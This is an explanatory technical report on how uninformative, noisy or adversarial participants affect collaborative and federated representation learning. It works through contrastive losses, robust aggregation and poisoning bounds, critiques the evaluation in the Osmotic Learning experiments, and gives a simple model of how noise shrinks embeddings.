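# Uninformative and misleading participants in collaborative representation learning

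## What is a shared representation, and what is an uninformative participant?

In collaborative representation learning, several parties train machine learning models to describe their different data in a common numerical form, without sharing the data itself. The parties may be hospitals, phones, roadside sensors or robots. Papers call them agents, clients, workers or views, depending on the field. This report calls them all participants.

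The methods assume that every participant has useful information to contribute. In practice, a sensor breaks, a clinic mislabels its records, a company joins only to get the finished model, and occasionally someone joins to sabotage it. Such participants can ruin the result or barely affect it, depending largely on what the participants exchange and how their data relate to each other.

### Encoders, embeddings and alignment

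*Osmotic Learning* (Colosi, Farahani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two roads, one with a weather sensor that measures rain and the other with a meter that detects congestion. If heavy rain on the first road tends to coincide with a traffic build-up on the second, the rain readings alone allow a fair guess about traffic on the second road.

To use this without pooling raw readings, each participant trains an encoder, a function (usually a neural network) that turns one data item into a fixed-length list of numbers called the item's embedding. The rain item might be an hour of rainfall readings and the traffic item an hour of vehicle counts. These differ in units and length, but both encoders output, say, 16 numbers. Training then moves the rain and traffic embeddings of the same hour closer together. If this works, the 16-dimensional space is a shared representation.

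The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, $u \cdot v / (\|u\|\,\|v\|)$, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Alignment is how similar participants' embeddings are for data about the same moment or object.

Participants' representations can be aligned and still be wrong. *On Representational Alignment among Embodied Agents* (Mastrogiovanni, 2026) describes a case where two robots each estimate when an object will reach a hand-off point and can compare only the difference between their estimates. An error that shifts both estimates by the same amount leaves that difference unchanged, so the robots can agree perfectly and both miss the hand-off. The shared error is harmless if they only need to move at the same time as each other.

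### Collapse and the contrastive loss

Both encoders can also reach perfect alignment by outputting the same vector for every hour. In this failure, called collapse, cosine similarity is always 1, but the embeddings carry no information about rain or traffic.

Taylor, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier tested an early version of this idea in *Socially Supervised Representation Learning* (2022, first circulated in 2021). They trained a population of autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and then rebuild the image from it. At each step, two of them received different images of the same class, such as two different handwritten sevens, and one of the losses pulled their codes together. That loss would be zero if every image had the same code, but identical codes can't be used to rebuild different images. They therefore kept the rebuilding task alongside this loss and added noise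 to the codes. Agents with different views of the same thing learned more useful representations than a single autoencoder or a population given identical views. The setup guaranteed that both images showed the same class, and an uninformative participant is one for whom that guarantee fails.

The more common protection today is a contrastive loss, which rewards a match only relative to non-matches. The standard form is InfoNCE, from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). Take a batch of $N$ hours, and let $a_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the rain embedding of hour $i$ and the traffic embedding of hour $j$. In the notation of Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, the loss from the rain side is

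$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(a_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(a_{ij}/\tau)}$$

and the final loss averages this with the same quantity computed from the traffic side. In words, it is a multiple-choice test: given the rain at 8 a.m., pick the 8 a.m. traffic out of $N$ candidates. The fraction is the probability the model puts on the right answer. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much small differences in similarity count.

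With a collapsed pair of encoders, every $a_{ij}$ is 1, so every fraction is $1/N$ and the loss is $\log N$, the same as for blind guessing. With eight candidates, that is about 2.08. At $\tau = 0.1$, embeddings that score 1 on matches and 0 on everything else would reduce the loss to roughly 0.0003. The loss on real rain and traffic data would be much higher, because one dry hour looks much like another, but any genuine relationship lets the encoders get below $\log N$.

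This also gives a fairly precise meaning to "uninformative". Lowering the InfoNCE loss $\mathcal{L}$ raises $\log N - \mathcal{L}$, a lower bound on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If a random number generator replaces the traffic meter, the mutual information is zero, so no pair of encoders can achieve an average loss below $\log N$ on fresh hours. They may still do so on the training hours by memorising them. The participant with the broken meter follows every instruction, but its data are unrelated to everyone else's.

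Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, proved that as the number of wrong candidates grows, the loss splits into two terms. Perfect alignment minimises one, and spreading the embeddings evenly over the sphere, where possible, minimises the other. They call this even spread uniformity. Chen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, trained an encoder on simulated particle decays of 100 types, with an adjustable weight on uniformity. At weight zero, the representation collapsed. When alignment and uniformity had equal weight, a classifier that looks up the nearest embeddings named the decay type correctly 63.3% of the time, against 59.0% when uniformity had a tenth of the weight of alignment. Ordinary InfoNCE scored 64.5%, slightly better than any of the hand-set weightings.

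Wang and Isola's proof concerns a single encoder, whereas each of the two roads has its own. Mager and colleagues gave two encoders identical starting weights and trained them on pairs of altered images of the same digit. At a temperature of 0.01, the two sets of embeddings, which overlapped at the start, separated almost at once. They explain that moving one whole set away from the other also reduces the similarity of the wrong pairs. Participants can therefore pass the matching test while their embeddings are in different regions of the space, so a low loss does not guarantee a high cosine similarity.

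The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of participants. *Aligned, yet distinct* (Vo, Martínez-García and colleagues, 2026) avoids comparing every pair by aligning each participant, here a data type (image, text, sound), to the mean of all their embeddings. However, that mean includes the embeddings of any uninformative participants.

*SCALE-COMM* (Abouelyazid and Hammad, 2026) describes a current multi-agent system for warehouse robots. Each robot encodes its position and list of possible deliveries as a short vector, and an InfoNCE term pulls together the vectors of robots in similar situations, such as two that face the same blocked aisle. All the robots share one encoder and its weights, which is an easier arrangement than that of the two roads.

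### Federated averaging and the two ways to split data

Most of the theory about bad participants comes from federated learning, where participants jointly train a model without sharing their records. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor, 2026) describes the standard procedure, federated averaging, or FedAvg. In each round, a server sends the current model parameters $\theta(t-1)$ to a random selection of participants. Each participant runs a few steps of ordinary training on its own data and returns its new parameters $\theta_k(t)$. The server then replaces the old model with the weighted average $\sum_k (n_k/n)\,\theta_k(t)$, where $n_k$ is the number of records participant $k$ holds and $n$ is the total for the selected group. The weights depend only on the number of records, so a participant with a million useless records gets more weight than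 one with a thousand good ones.

FedAvg in this form suits a horizontal split, in which participants hold the same features for different records, such as two hospitals that run the same blood tests on different patients. In a vertical split, they hold different features of the same records. Bourgerie and colleagues give the example of one hospital that diagnoses respiratory disease by radiography and another that uses respiratory tests. The two roads are also a vertical split, with each hour as a record. Participants in a vertical split need separate encoders, and someone has to match their records by patient or time. A participant can therefore be uninformative because its records are misaligned, a problem with no real counterpart in a horizontal split. For example, a traffic meter with scrambled timestamps holds good data, but none of it matches the other participants' data.

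### Kinds of bad participant

The table is ordered roughly from least to most freedom to do harm. "Bounded" means there is a limit on how far one participant can move the shared result in a single round.

| Participant | Follows the protocol? | Influence bounded? | Errors independent or shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random data | Yes | Yes | Mostly independent |
| Structured but unrelated data | Yes | Yes | Steady over time; shared if several hold the same kind |
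| Corrupted labels | Yes | Yes | Independent if random, shared if systematic |
| Free-rider | No, it skips the training | Yes in the simplest form, but only by its own choice | No error of its own, or independent noise |
| Arbitrary messages | No | Not under plain averaging | Shared if the senders collude |

A participant with random data is like a broken sensor. Two broken sensors produce unrelated noise, so their effects on an average tend to cancel, and they mainly dilute the other participants' contributions. They don't cancel completely, because networks trained on noise can drift in similar ways, for instance towards a constant output. *Collaboratively Learning Federated Models from Noisy Decentralized Data* (2024) treats a related case, in which participants' inputs are corrupted without malice.

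Structured but unrelated data is like the readings from a tide gauge wired into the road network, which are regular and easy to learn but have nothing to do with traffic. *Overcoming Noisy and Irrelevant Data in Federated Learning* (Tuor, Wang and colleagues, 2020) starts from the observation that often only part of a participant's data is relevant to the task, and that the rest harms training. Structured, unrelated data is more harmful than noise because a tide gauge pulls the shared representation in the same direction every round, and two tide gauges correlate with each other far more strongly than rain does with traffic.

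Corrupted labels are wrong answers attached to sound inputs. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes random label flipping from targeted flipping, such as marking stop signs as speed limits. Random flips partly average out, but targeted flips all push in the same direction, which makes their source misleading rather than merely uninformative. The damage is still limited, and *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that when participants' data differ enough, plain averaging achieves the best possible order of error against attacks that change only the labels.

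A free-rider wants the finished model without doing the work. *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) points out that a participant with no data has a reason to invent updates if taking part earns a reward. The easiest method, analysed in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi, 2020), is to send back the model just received. If three participants out of ten with equal weights do this, the average still moves in the honest direction, at 70% of the speed. The paper proves that the process can still converge to the model the honest participants would have reached. Because an unchanged model is easy to spot, the paper also studies free-riders who add random changes as a disguise. A free-rider breaks the rules but may do less harm than a participant who follows them with flipped labels. It sits lower in the table because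 nothing in the protocol limits it to that lesser harm.

The last kind of participant, called Byzantine, may send any message at all. The name comes from a classic puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan while some of them are traitors. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, assume that such participants can collude and see everything the honest ones exchange with the server. If the server takes a plain average, one participant who knows the other nine messages can choose the result. Robust aggregators are rules that replace the average to limit this influence.

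Two results suggest that the gap between such an all-knowing attacker and bad data (called data poisoning when deliberate), which is arguably the realistic threat, is smaller than it looks. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) shows that in a broad class of personalised federated systems, where each participant gets its own model, an attacker can do with poisoned data anything it can do with arbitrary gradients (the update vectors participants send). *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) proves that for a large class of training problems, the unavoidable error is of the same order under both threats.

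That second result concerns how well the model fits the honest participants' training objective. Boudou and colleagues look instead at performance on unseen data, where the two threats differ. They measure how much the trained model can change when a single honest record changes. With $f$ bad participants out of $n$, poisoned data adds a penalty proportional to $f/(n-f)$, a ratio that stays below 1 as long as the bad participants are a minority. Under the robust rule they analyse, Byzantine messages can add at least the order of $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$ once a third of the group is bad, and that grows without limit as $f$ approaches $n/2$. A poisoned participant commits to its data before training starts, and the loss function caps the size of its gradients. A Byzantine participant can watch the honest messages and respond to a small change in them with an enormous message of its own. So the distinction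 between poisoned and Byzantine participants seems worth keeping, at least where bad participants are numerous.

### Honest participants with unusual data

Honest participants usually have data that differ in real ways, which is called heterogeneity, and this makes uninformative and misleading participants much harder to identify. Bourgerie and colleagues mention a hospital in a polluted area, which records far more respiratory disease than one where the air is clean. A filter that removes outliers may discard the patients the other hospitals know least about. They also describe hospitals that use different standards for diagnosing hypertension from the same blood pressure, so each hospital's labels look corrupted to the other. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues warn that detection methods based on outliers may fail to distinguish such natural variation from an attack.

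Better detection cannot fully remove the difficulty. In the 2024 paper by Farhadkhani and colleagues, the unavoidable error is of order $(f/n)\cdot\zeta^2/\mu$, where $\zeta^2$ bounds how far honest participants' gradients differ from their average and $\mu$ describes the shape of the loss. A small example shows the idea behind the proof. Ten participants each report a number, and the server knows that up to three may be bad. Seven report A and three report B. If the three who report B are bad, the right answer is A. If they are honest but unusual, and three of the seven who report A are bad, the honest average lies three-sevenths of the way from A to B. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so any rule that uses only the messages must be wrong in at least one of them.

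The size of the error depends on how far apart A and B could honestly be. If honest participants all had the same data, $\zeta$ would be zero, the second story would be impossible and this part of the error would vanish. If the same share of bad records is spread evenly over all participants, the corresponding error does not depend on $\zeta$. The problem is harder when the bad records are concentrated in a few participants whose data is entirely bad, and the difficulty increases as the honest participants differ more.

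## What happened when half the agents were given random data?

Colosi and colleagues tested this concentrated kind of contamination in a small experiment. They trained two participants with closely related data, then repeated the training with two more participants that received only random numbers. The original two ended up almost as well aligned as in the first run. They presented the work at IJCNN, a neural network conference, in Rome in the summer of 2025 and posted a preprint that December.

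They call the two newcomers "misleading agents", although "uninformative" fits better, since random numbers do not pull the other agents in any consistent direction. The result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the headline "accuracy" of 0.9935 doesn't measure what most readers would expect, and the method includes a clustering step that may have removed the two newcomers partway through training.

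### One epoch of Osmotic Learning

Each participant in Osmotic Learning trains its own encoder, and a central server, the diffuser, coordinates the participants. The encoders can differ in design as long as they all output vectors of the same length. The participants' data must share a common order, usually time, so that item $t$ refers to the same moment for everyone.

The diffuser starts by sending out some initial reference parameters. After that, training goes batch by batch. Each participant runs a batch of its own data through its encoder (the forward pass), which gives one embedding $e_i^{(t)}$ for each moment $t$. It sends these embeddings to the diffuser and keeps the data. For each moment, the diffuser then computes the point with the smallest total distance to all the embeddings:

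$$e_{ctx}^{(t)} = \arg\min_{e} \sum_{i} d\big(e_i^{(t)}, e\big)$$

This point is the context embedding, which the diffuser sends back as a target for everyone.

The effect of the random data depends heavily on the distance $d$. Colosi and colleagues leave $d$ open in the general method and use mean squared error for the alignment loss in their experiments. If the diffuser also uses squared error, setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives the plain mean, $e_{ctx}^{(t)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i^{(t)}$, so a participant that sends noise has as much weight as any other.

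Suppose embeddings have two dimensions and four sensors send their embeddings for 8 a.m. The rain sensor sends (1.0, 0.2), the traffic meter sends (0.8, 0.0), and two broken sensors send (−0.4, 0.6) and (0.2, −1.0). The mean is (0.4, −0.05). Without the broken sensors it would be (0.9, 0.1), so they have pulled the target more than halfway to zero.

Each participant now computes its loss, which has two parts. The alignment loss is the distance to the target:

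$$L_{align,i}^{(t)} = d\big(e_i^{(t)}, e_{ctx}^{(t)}\big)$$

For the rain sensor in the example, this comes to 0.21, against 0.01 if the target left out the broken sensors. On its own, the alignment loss would reward collapse. The information-preservation loss works against that:

$$L_{pres,i}^{(t)} = -I\big(e_i^{(t)}, \mathcal{X}_i^{(t)}\big)$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information between the embedding and the participant's own data $\mathcal{X}_i$, which is zero if the embedding is constant. The total is a weighted sum:

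$$L_{total,i}^{(t)} = \lambda L_{align,i}^{(t)} + (1-\lambda) L_{pres,i}^{(t)}$$

With $\lambda = 1$ nothing prevents collapse, and with $\lambda = 0$ the participants have no reason to agree. Colosi and colleagues don't report the value of $\lambda$ they used. They approximate the mutual information with a contrastive loss at a temperature of 0.1, but don't specify which pairs count as matches.

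The preservation loss depends only on a participant's own data, so it doesn't distinguish useful information from useless information. It rewards a broken sensor for encoding its noise faithfully just as much as it rewards a traffic meter for encoding traffic. This may help the other participants, because a broken sensor whose embeddings jump around would stand out more than one that produced a constant vector near the middle of the space.

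Once every participant has updated its weights, the cycle repeats with the next batch. One pass through all the batches is an epoch. At the end of an epoch, the diffuser can sort participants into groups, which the paper calls sub-contexts. It groups participants together if the similarity of their embeddings reaches a threshold $\tau$. Each group gets its own context embedding, computed only from its members. A participant can belong to several groups, and the diffuser does all this without notifying the participants. If the rain sensor and the traffic meter form their own group, their target moves to (0.9, 0.1), and the broken sensors no longer affect it.

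### The three experiments

Colosi and colleagues tested the method in a simulator, on artificial time series whose relationships they had designed. Every encoder was a GRU, a type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time, with 20 hidden units and a final layer that outputs five numbers. The encoder for a participant with a single data series has only 1,485 adjustable parameters. Each input was a window of ten consecutive readings. Each series had 1,000 samples for training and 200 for testing, which the encoders processed in chronological batches of 50. Every two epochs, the diffuser compared 20 randomly chosen embeddings from each participant and grouped participants at a threshold of 0.97.

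The first experiment had two participants, Agent 0 and Agent 1, with one series each. Agent 0's series mostly follows Agent 1's, except in phases where Agent 1's stays flat while Agent 0's oscillates. After five epochs, test accuracy was 0.9984.

A similarity matrix shows what is behind that number in more detail. Each row is a moment for one participant, each column is a moment for the other, and the colour of a cell shows how similar the two embeddings are. The cosine similarities are squared, keeping their sign, so that strong matches stand out. The matrix for Agents 0 and 1 has a clear diagonal, which means their embeddings agree at the same moment.

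Between steps 50 and 100, both participants' embeddings also represent the phase as stationary, even though Agent 0's readings oscillate. The paper counts this as a success because the two participants do not share the oscillation. But if the oscillation were an early sign of a fault on Agent 0's side, anyone who relied on the embeddings alone could miss it. The preservation loss evidently did not keep the oscillation in the embeddings.

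The second experiment added two participants with readings drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. All four were trained for five epochs, and the reported accuracy peaked at 0.9935 in the last epoch. The matrix for Agents 0 and 1 kept its pattern. The matrices for the noise participants looked disorganised, with no dominant diagonal.

This is about what one would expect from unrelated embeddings. In five dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions averages zero, but its standard deviation is about 0.45, so quite a few cells will show fairly high similarity by chance. Random data cannot produce a consistent match at the same moment, so the missing diagonal is better evidence than the general disorder.

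The third experiment ran for 30 epochs with five participants. Agents 0 and 1 kept their data, with a constant offset added. Agents 2 and 3 had series that moved in opposite directions. Agent 4 had two series, each partly correlated with those of Agents 2 and 3. One of Agent 4's series also contained a sine wave.

Agents 0 and 1 formed one of the intended groups, and Agents 2, 3 and 4 formed the other. The opposite movements did not prevent this, because a series that always falls when another rises is as informative about it as one that rises with it, and an encoder only has to learn to flip the sign. Accuracy peaked at 0.9954 in epoch 23.

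At intermediate stages, the diffuser wrongly grouped Agent 1 with Agent 2, and Agent 1 with Agent 3, although their series were designed to belong to different groups. According to the paper, the alignment loss first draws all the agents towards a common representation, and the preservation loss starts to separate the groups only when the embeddings are similar enough. So for a while the similarity comes from the training itself, and a threshold on similarity can group agents that have little in common.

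In some ways this is a harder test than the one with random numbers, though the paper doesn't present it as a test of robustness. For Agents 0 and 1, the other three participants are unrelated, like the tide gauge in the road network. The correct groups eventually formed, but in a run six times as long as the one with noise. No comparable experiment shows what would happen if unrelated participants far outnumbered related ones, or if training stopped while the wrong groups were in place.

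### What does "accuracy" measure?

Accuracy usually means the share of answers a model gets right. In these experiments, there are no right answers. Colosi and colleagues define accuracy as the average similarity over all pairs of participants and all $T$ moments:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)T} \sum_{t} \sum_{i<j} s\big(e_i^{(t)}, e_j^{(t)}\big)$$

Here $s$ is cosine similarity rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The paper does not give the rescaling formula, but the natural choice is $(1+\cos)/2$, which gives perpendicular vectors a score of 0.5.

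Collapsed encoders would get a perfect score of 1, and partial collapse can also produce a high score. For example, two participants might have embeddings $(10, x)$ and $(10, y)$, where $x$ and $y$ vary independently between −1 and 1. Only the second coordinates carry information, and they are unrelated, but the score is about 0.998, roughly what the matched pair achieved in the first experiment.

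For this reason, the similarity matrices are more convincing than the scores. Embeddings of the $(10, x)$ kind would give a matrix with high similarity everywhere, so the diagonal would barely stand out. The clear diagonal for Agents 0 and 1 is fairly good evidence that their encoders had learned something about the data, both before and after the noise participants joined.

However, a picture doesn't measure how much they learned. One way to measure this would be to use the multiple-choice test behind InfoNCE, with all of Agent 1's roughly 200 test embeddings as the candidates. Guessing would succeed about one time in 200, so any improvement on that would be easy to interpret.

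A test on a real task, such as predicting traffic from rain, would be even better, but the authors never use an embedding to predict anything.

*Cordial Learning* (Shitrit and Bistritz, 2026) studies a similar arrangement and does measure performance on tasks. Its participants also have correlated data and exchange short embeddings for the same moment, but each has its own labelled task, and success is measured by the total prediction error. In one example, every participant sees a single handwritten digit, and adjacent digits must add up to 10. If a participant cannot tell whether its digit is a 1 or a 7, a neighbour's embedding that suggests a 3 indicates that it is a 7.

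A neighbour that always sends the same vector leaves the error as high as it would be without that neighbour. Two such neighbours could still score perfectly as a pair under the accuracy measure in Osmotic Learning.

Unlike Osmotic Learning, the approach in *Cordial Learning* needs labels. Its convergence proof also covers only linear models, and assumes that what each participant learns to extract for its own task contains everything the others need from it. So the two methods are not direct competitors, but the same kind of evaluation would work for Osmotic Learning. One could train a small model to predict Agent 1's readings from Agent 0's embeddings, once with the noise participants present and once without, and compare the errors.

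### Were the noise participants still in the average?

The score of 0.9935 could not plausibly be an average over all four participants. Four participants make six pairs. One is the matched pair, which scores close to 1. Each of the other five includes at least one noise participant and should score about 0.5 on average if the noise embeddings are unrelated to the rest. The overall average would then be $(1 + 5 \times 0.5)/6 \approx 0.58$. The same reasoning applies to the experiment with five participants, where four pairs lie within a group and six lie across groups.

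| Experiment | Epochs | Reported accuracy | Rough accuracy over all pairs, if unrelated pairs score 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two matched participants | 5 | 0.9984 | Same (there is only one pair) |
| Two matched, two with noise | 5 | 0.9935 | 0.58 |
| Groups of two and three | 30 | 0.9954 (peak, epoch 23) | 0.70 |

All four participants could reach 0.9935 together only if their embeddings were nearly constant, which the disorganised matrices make unlikely. So the figure must leave out the pairs with noise participants. Under the paper's definition, once groups have formed, accuracy is computed within each group and then averaged across groups. The paper doesn't report which groups formed in the noise experiment. Either the figure follows this definition and the diffuser had separated the noise participants from the matched pair by the fifth epoch, or the figure was calculated for the matched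 pair alone.

If the diffuser did separate the matched pair from the noise participants, noise affected the pair for only part of its training, so the experiment shows something different from what it seems to show. Once a matched pair has its own group, it trains towards its own mean, and the noise participants no longer affect its target. A series of 1,000 readings gives 991 windows of length ten, or 20 batches per epoch, so five epochs amount to about 100 updates. The first check for groups presumably came after the second epoch. If the pair passed it, the noise participants affected its target for only the first 40 updates, and the remaining 60 in effect continued the first experiment. If the pair passed only at the next check, after epoch four, the noise participants affected its target for the first 80 updates.

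That result would still be useful, because the system would have found and isolated two noise participants within a few epochs. But it would not show that two matched participants can stay aligned while half of their target is noise.

The grouping also makes the score partly circular. Participants enter a group only if their similarity reaches 0.97, so the average similarity within a group will normally be high even if the embeddings are poor. This isn't guaranteed, because the diffuser checks a small sample during training and the final score comes from test data. Even so, 0.97 is a more sensible baseline for these scores than zero.

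It is also unclear how participants that end up alone were scored, because the accuracy formula divides by zero for a group of one. If they were left out, the matched pair's own score was 0.9935. If each was counted as a perfect 1, the pair scored 0.9805, and 0.9935 is the average over three groups (the pair and two single participants).

The pair's embeddings were about 5 degrees apart without the noise participants. With them, the gap was 9 degrees on the first reading and 16 on the second. Either would count as close alignment, but the distance from a perfect score grew at least fourfold, which is easy to miss when comparing 0.9984 with 0.9935. Some or all of the difference may be chance, since the authors report a single figure for each experiment and no repeated runs from different random starting weights.

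It is also unclear how much of the alignment came from training. If the diffuser sends every agent the same initial reference parameters, Agents 0 and 1 would begin with identical encoders and closely related data, so their embeddings might be quite similar before the first update. A score for the untrained encoders would settle this, but the authors give none for the first two experiments.

### What the experiments left out

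The paper tests only two shares of noise participants, none out of two and two out of four. Two points cannot show whether alignment declines gradually as the share rises or stays high up to some limit and then drops. All the data are artificial, with clean patterns designed to be related. Real rain and traffic are related much more loosely, and a threshold of 0.97 might well put them in separate groups. The method would then protect them from noise, but it would also end their collaboration.

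No participant in the paper tries to do damage. An attacker would have an obvious way around the grouping, because the diffuser sends every participant the context embeddings. The batches come in chronological order, so it could store the context embeddings from one epoch and send them back as its own in the next. The attacker would look like an excellent match and could enter the group, then shift its embeddings in any direction it chose. A free-rider with no data could use the same trick to keep its place.

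The noise participants also had separate streams of random numbers. If both had received the same stream, they would have been as easy to align as any two participants could be, and the diffuser could have given them a group with an accuracy close to 1. Osmotic Learning looks for data that are related to each other, whether or not they are useful.

Colosi and colleagues list three directions for future work: combining the method with attention mechanisms, using preprocessed data, and scaling up to real deployments. None directly addresses the gaps above, although attention mechanisms could weight participants differently, which might reduce the influence of noise. There is no obvious follow-up by the same authors.

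The most informative missing experiment would take little compute. It would train the same four participants for 30 epochs instead of five, with the grouping switched off so that the noise participants stay in the mean throughout, and it would report the similarity of the matched pair separately.

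## Why can well-matched agents still agree when others send noise?

A simple model, not taken from Colosi and colleagues, reduces Osmotic Learning to its alignment step. It has no grouping, each embedding has a single coordinate, and every participant trains until it can improve no further before the diffuser updates the target. For that experiment, the model predicts that independent noise will shorten the embeddings of the two well-matched participants without changing their direction, so their cosine similarity will stay high.

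### The best response to a noisy target

Suppose $k$ participants are informative and all send the same value $s$ for a given hour. Over many hours, $s$ has mean 0 and variance 1. Another $m$ participants send noise values $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_m$, which also have mean 0 and variance 1 and are independent of $s$ and of each other. Under squared distance, the context embedding is the mean:

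$$c = \frac{k s + \sum_{j} \varepsilon_j}{k+m}$$

Each informative participant now adjusts its encoder $f$ to make the expected squared distance $E[(f(x)-c)^2]$ as small as possible, where $x$ is its own data. By a standard result in statistics, the best choice is the expected value of the target given that data:

$$f^*(x) = E[c \mid x] = \frac{k}{k+m}\, s$$

The noise has dropped out because nothing in the rain data helps to predict a random number generator. Similarly, someone who has to guess the outdoor temperature plus the roll of a die does best by estimating the temperature and adding 3.5 every time. The die makes the guesses less accurate, but it doesn't change the best estimate of the temperature.

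With two informative participants and two that send noise, the best response is $s/2$. Both informative participants learn this response, so their embeddings still point the same way. The embeddings are half as long, but cosine similarity does not depend on length. The noise also leaves an average squared error of $m/(k+m)^2 = 0.125$, which training cannot remove.

### How strong is the signal in the mean?

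Real participants have to find the best response from limited data, so it matters how much of the target is signal. The signal part of the mean has variance $k^2/(k+m)^2$ and the noise part has variance $m/(k+m)^2$, so the signal-to-noise ratio is $k^2/m$. If the $m$ participants all send the same unrelated signal, like several tide gauges on one coast, their contributions no longer cancel and the ratio is $(k/m)^2$.

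| Informative, uninformative | Share of the signal's size left in the mean | Ratio, independent noise | Ratio, same unrelated signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 and 40 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.06 |

The proportion of contaminated agents does not by itself determine whether well-matched agents can still agree. When half the agents send independent noise, a group of 20 has a target five times cleaner than a group of four. If the contamination comes from tide gauges that all agree, a larger group does not help.

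Training averages over many hours, which makes even the ratio of 0.5 less of a problem. In one batch of 50 hours with two informative and two noise participants, an informative participant would estimate the best multiple of $s$ as 0.5, give or take 0.05. With eight noise participants, the estimate would be 0.2, give or take 0.04, which is a larger relative error. One batch would still usually give the right sign, and 20 batches would reduce the error to about 0.01 in both cases.

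### Shrinkage and collapse

The shorter embeddings feed into the next target. The informative participants now send $s/2$, so their next best response is $s/4$. Each round multiplies the signal by $k/(k+m)$, and after five rounds with two noise participants it is down to 1/32 of its original size. Real training takes many small steps instead of jumping to the best response, so the signal shrinks more slowly but still approaches zero.

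The noise shrinks too. A noise participant can predict only its own contribution to the target, so its best response is $1/(k+m)$ of what it sent before, or a quarter in this example. After one round, the signal-to-noise ratio of the mean has risen from 2 to 8. Alignment alone would therefore make the target less noisy even as the target collapses. An unrelated signal shared by all $m$ participants fades more slowly, since it shrinks only to $m/(k+m)$ of its size each round. With eight tide gauges and two road sensors, the tide signal keeps 80% of its size each round and the road signal keeps 20%.

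The same arithmetic may explain why Agent 0's oscillation disappeared from its embeddings in the first Osmotic Learning experiment, which had no noise participants. Agent 1's data had no similar oscillation, so only Agent 0 contributed it to the target, and each round would halve that contribution. Alignment has the same effect on a participant's private information as on a broken sensor's noise.

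Constants, by contrast, don't shrink, because every participant can learn to predict them, just as the guesser can always add 3.5. Even a network fed with noise rarely has an average output of exactly zero. Suppose the average embedding has a constant 0.5 in one coordinate and the signal in another. At first, two hours with signals of 1 and −1 have embeddings (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), with a cosine similarity of −0.6. After three rounds with two noise participants, the embeddings are (0.5, 0.125) and (0.5, −0.125), and the similarity is 0.88. Hours with opposite signals now look alike, and a score based on average similarity would rise as the distinction between them faded.

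The preservation loss is supposed to prevent this, but mutual information does not change when an encoder multiplies its output by a fixed nonzero number. In exact arithmetic, an embedding 1/32 as long carries the same information. The loss as written therefore rules out a constant embedding but does not stop the encoder from approaching one. The contrastive approximation may not do much better. If it uses cosine similarity, it also ignores length, and it starts to counteract the shrinking only when a constant term makes the embeddings of different hours look alike.

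Suppose the preservation loss does resist shrinkage, and that its term in the total loss is $-(1-\lambda)\log a$, where $a$ is the typical size of the embedding. With $k$ informative and $m$ noise participants, this term balances the alignment term when $a^2 = (1-\lambda)(k+m)/(2\lambda m)$. If $\lambda = 0.5$, $a$ is 1 for two informative and two noise participants and 0.79 for two and eight, and it stays above about 0.71 however many noise participants are added.

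The preservation loss prevents collapse, but it does not make participants agree. The rain sensor moves towards the traffic meter because the traffic meter contributes to the mean. Its weight in the mean is 1/2 when the two are alone, 1/4 with two noise participants and 1/10 with eight. Adding noise participants reduces this weight but does not weaken the preservation loss, so the pair should drift apart somewhat. This drift could explain the slightly lower score in the experiment with noise, but the difference could also be due to chance.

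*Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) describes a newer way to counter collapse. The method averages the embeddings of matched items from different data types and adds a loss that spreads these averages through the space. Spreading out each data type separately, as in Wang and Isola's uniformity, would disturb the alignment between them. However, noise also spreads out the averages. In the model above, it accounts for a third of the variance of the mean with two noise participants and two thirds with eight, so the loss would partly reward variation that carries no information.

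### When noise does mislead an encoder

Participants have to estimate expected values from data, and their estimates are unreliable when data are scarce. A linear encoder with $p$ adjustable weights, fitted to $N$ hours of pure noise, will explain about $p/(N-1)$ of the noise's variance by chance. With 20 weights, that is 41% for 50 hours of data and 2% for 1,000 hours.

The encoders in Osmotic Learning have more parameters than there are training windows, so they could in principle memorise much of the training data. The noise participants' readings are also the same in every epoch, so the other participants could learn them through repetition. Five epochs are probably too few for that, and memorised noise would lower the similarity on test data. Memorisation would be a more serious concern in a run of several hundred epochs.

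More data does not help if honest data really do predict the false signal. Let $u$ be the signal that all $m$ tide gauges send. The best response becomes

$$E[c \mid x] = \frac{k s + m\,E[u \mid x]}{k+m}$$

and the second term no longer vanishes if $x$ contains any clue to the tide. High tide comes roughly 50 minutes later each day, so for a few days it can coincide with the morning rush hour. Over several weeks the match averages out, but a participant that trains on three days of traffic would find the tide quite predictable.

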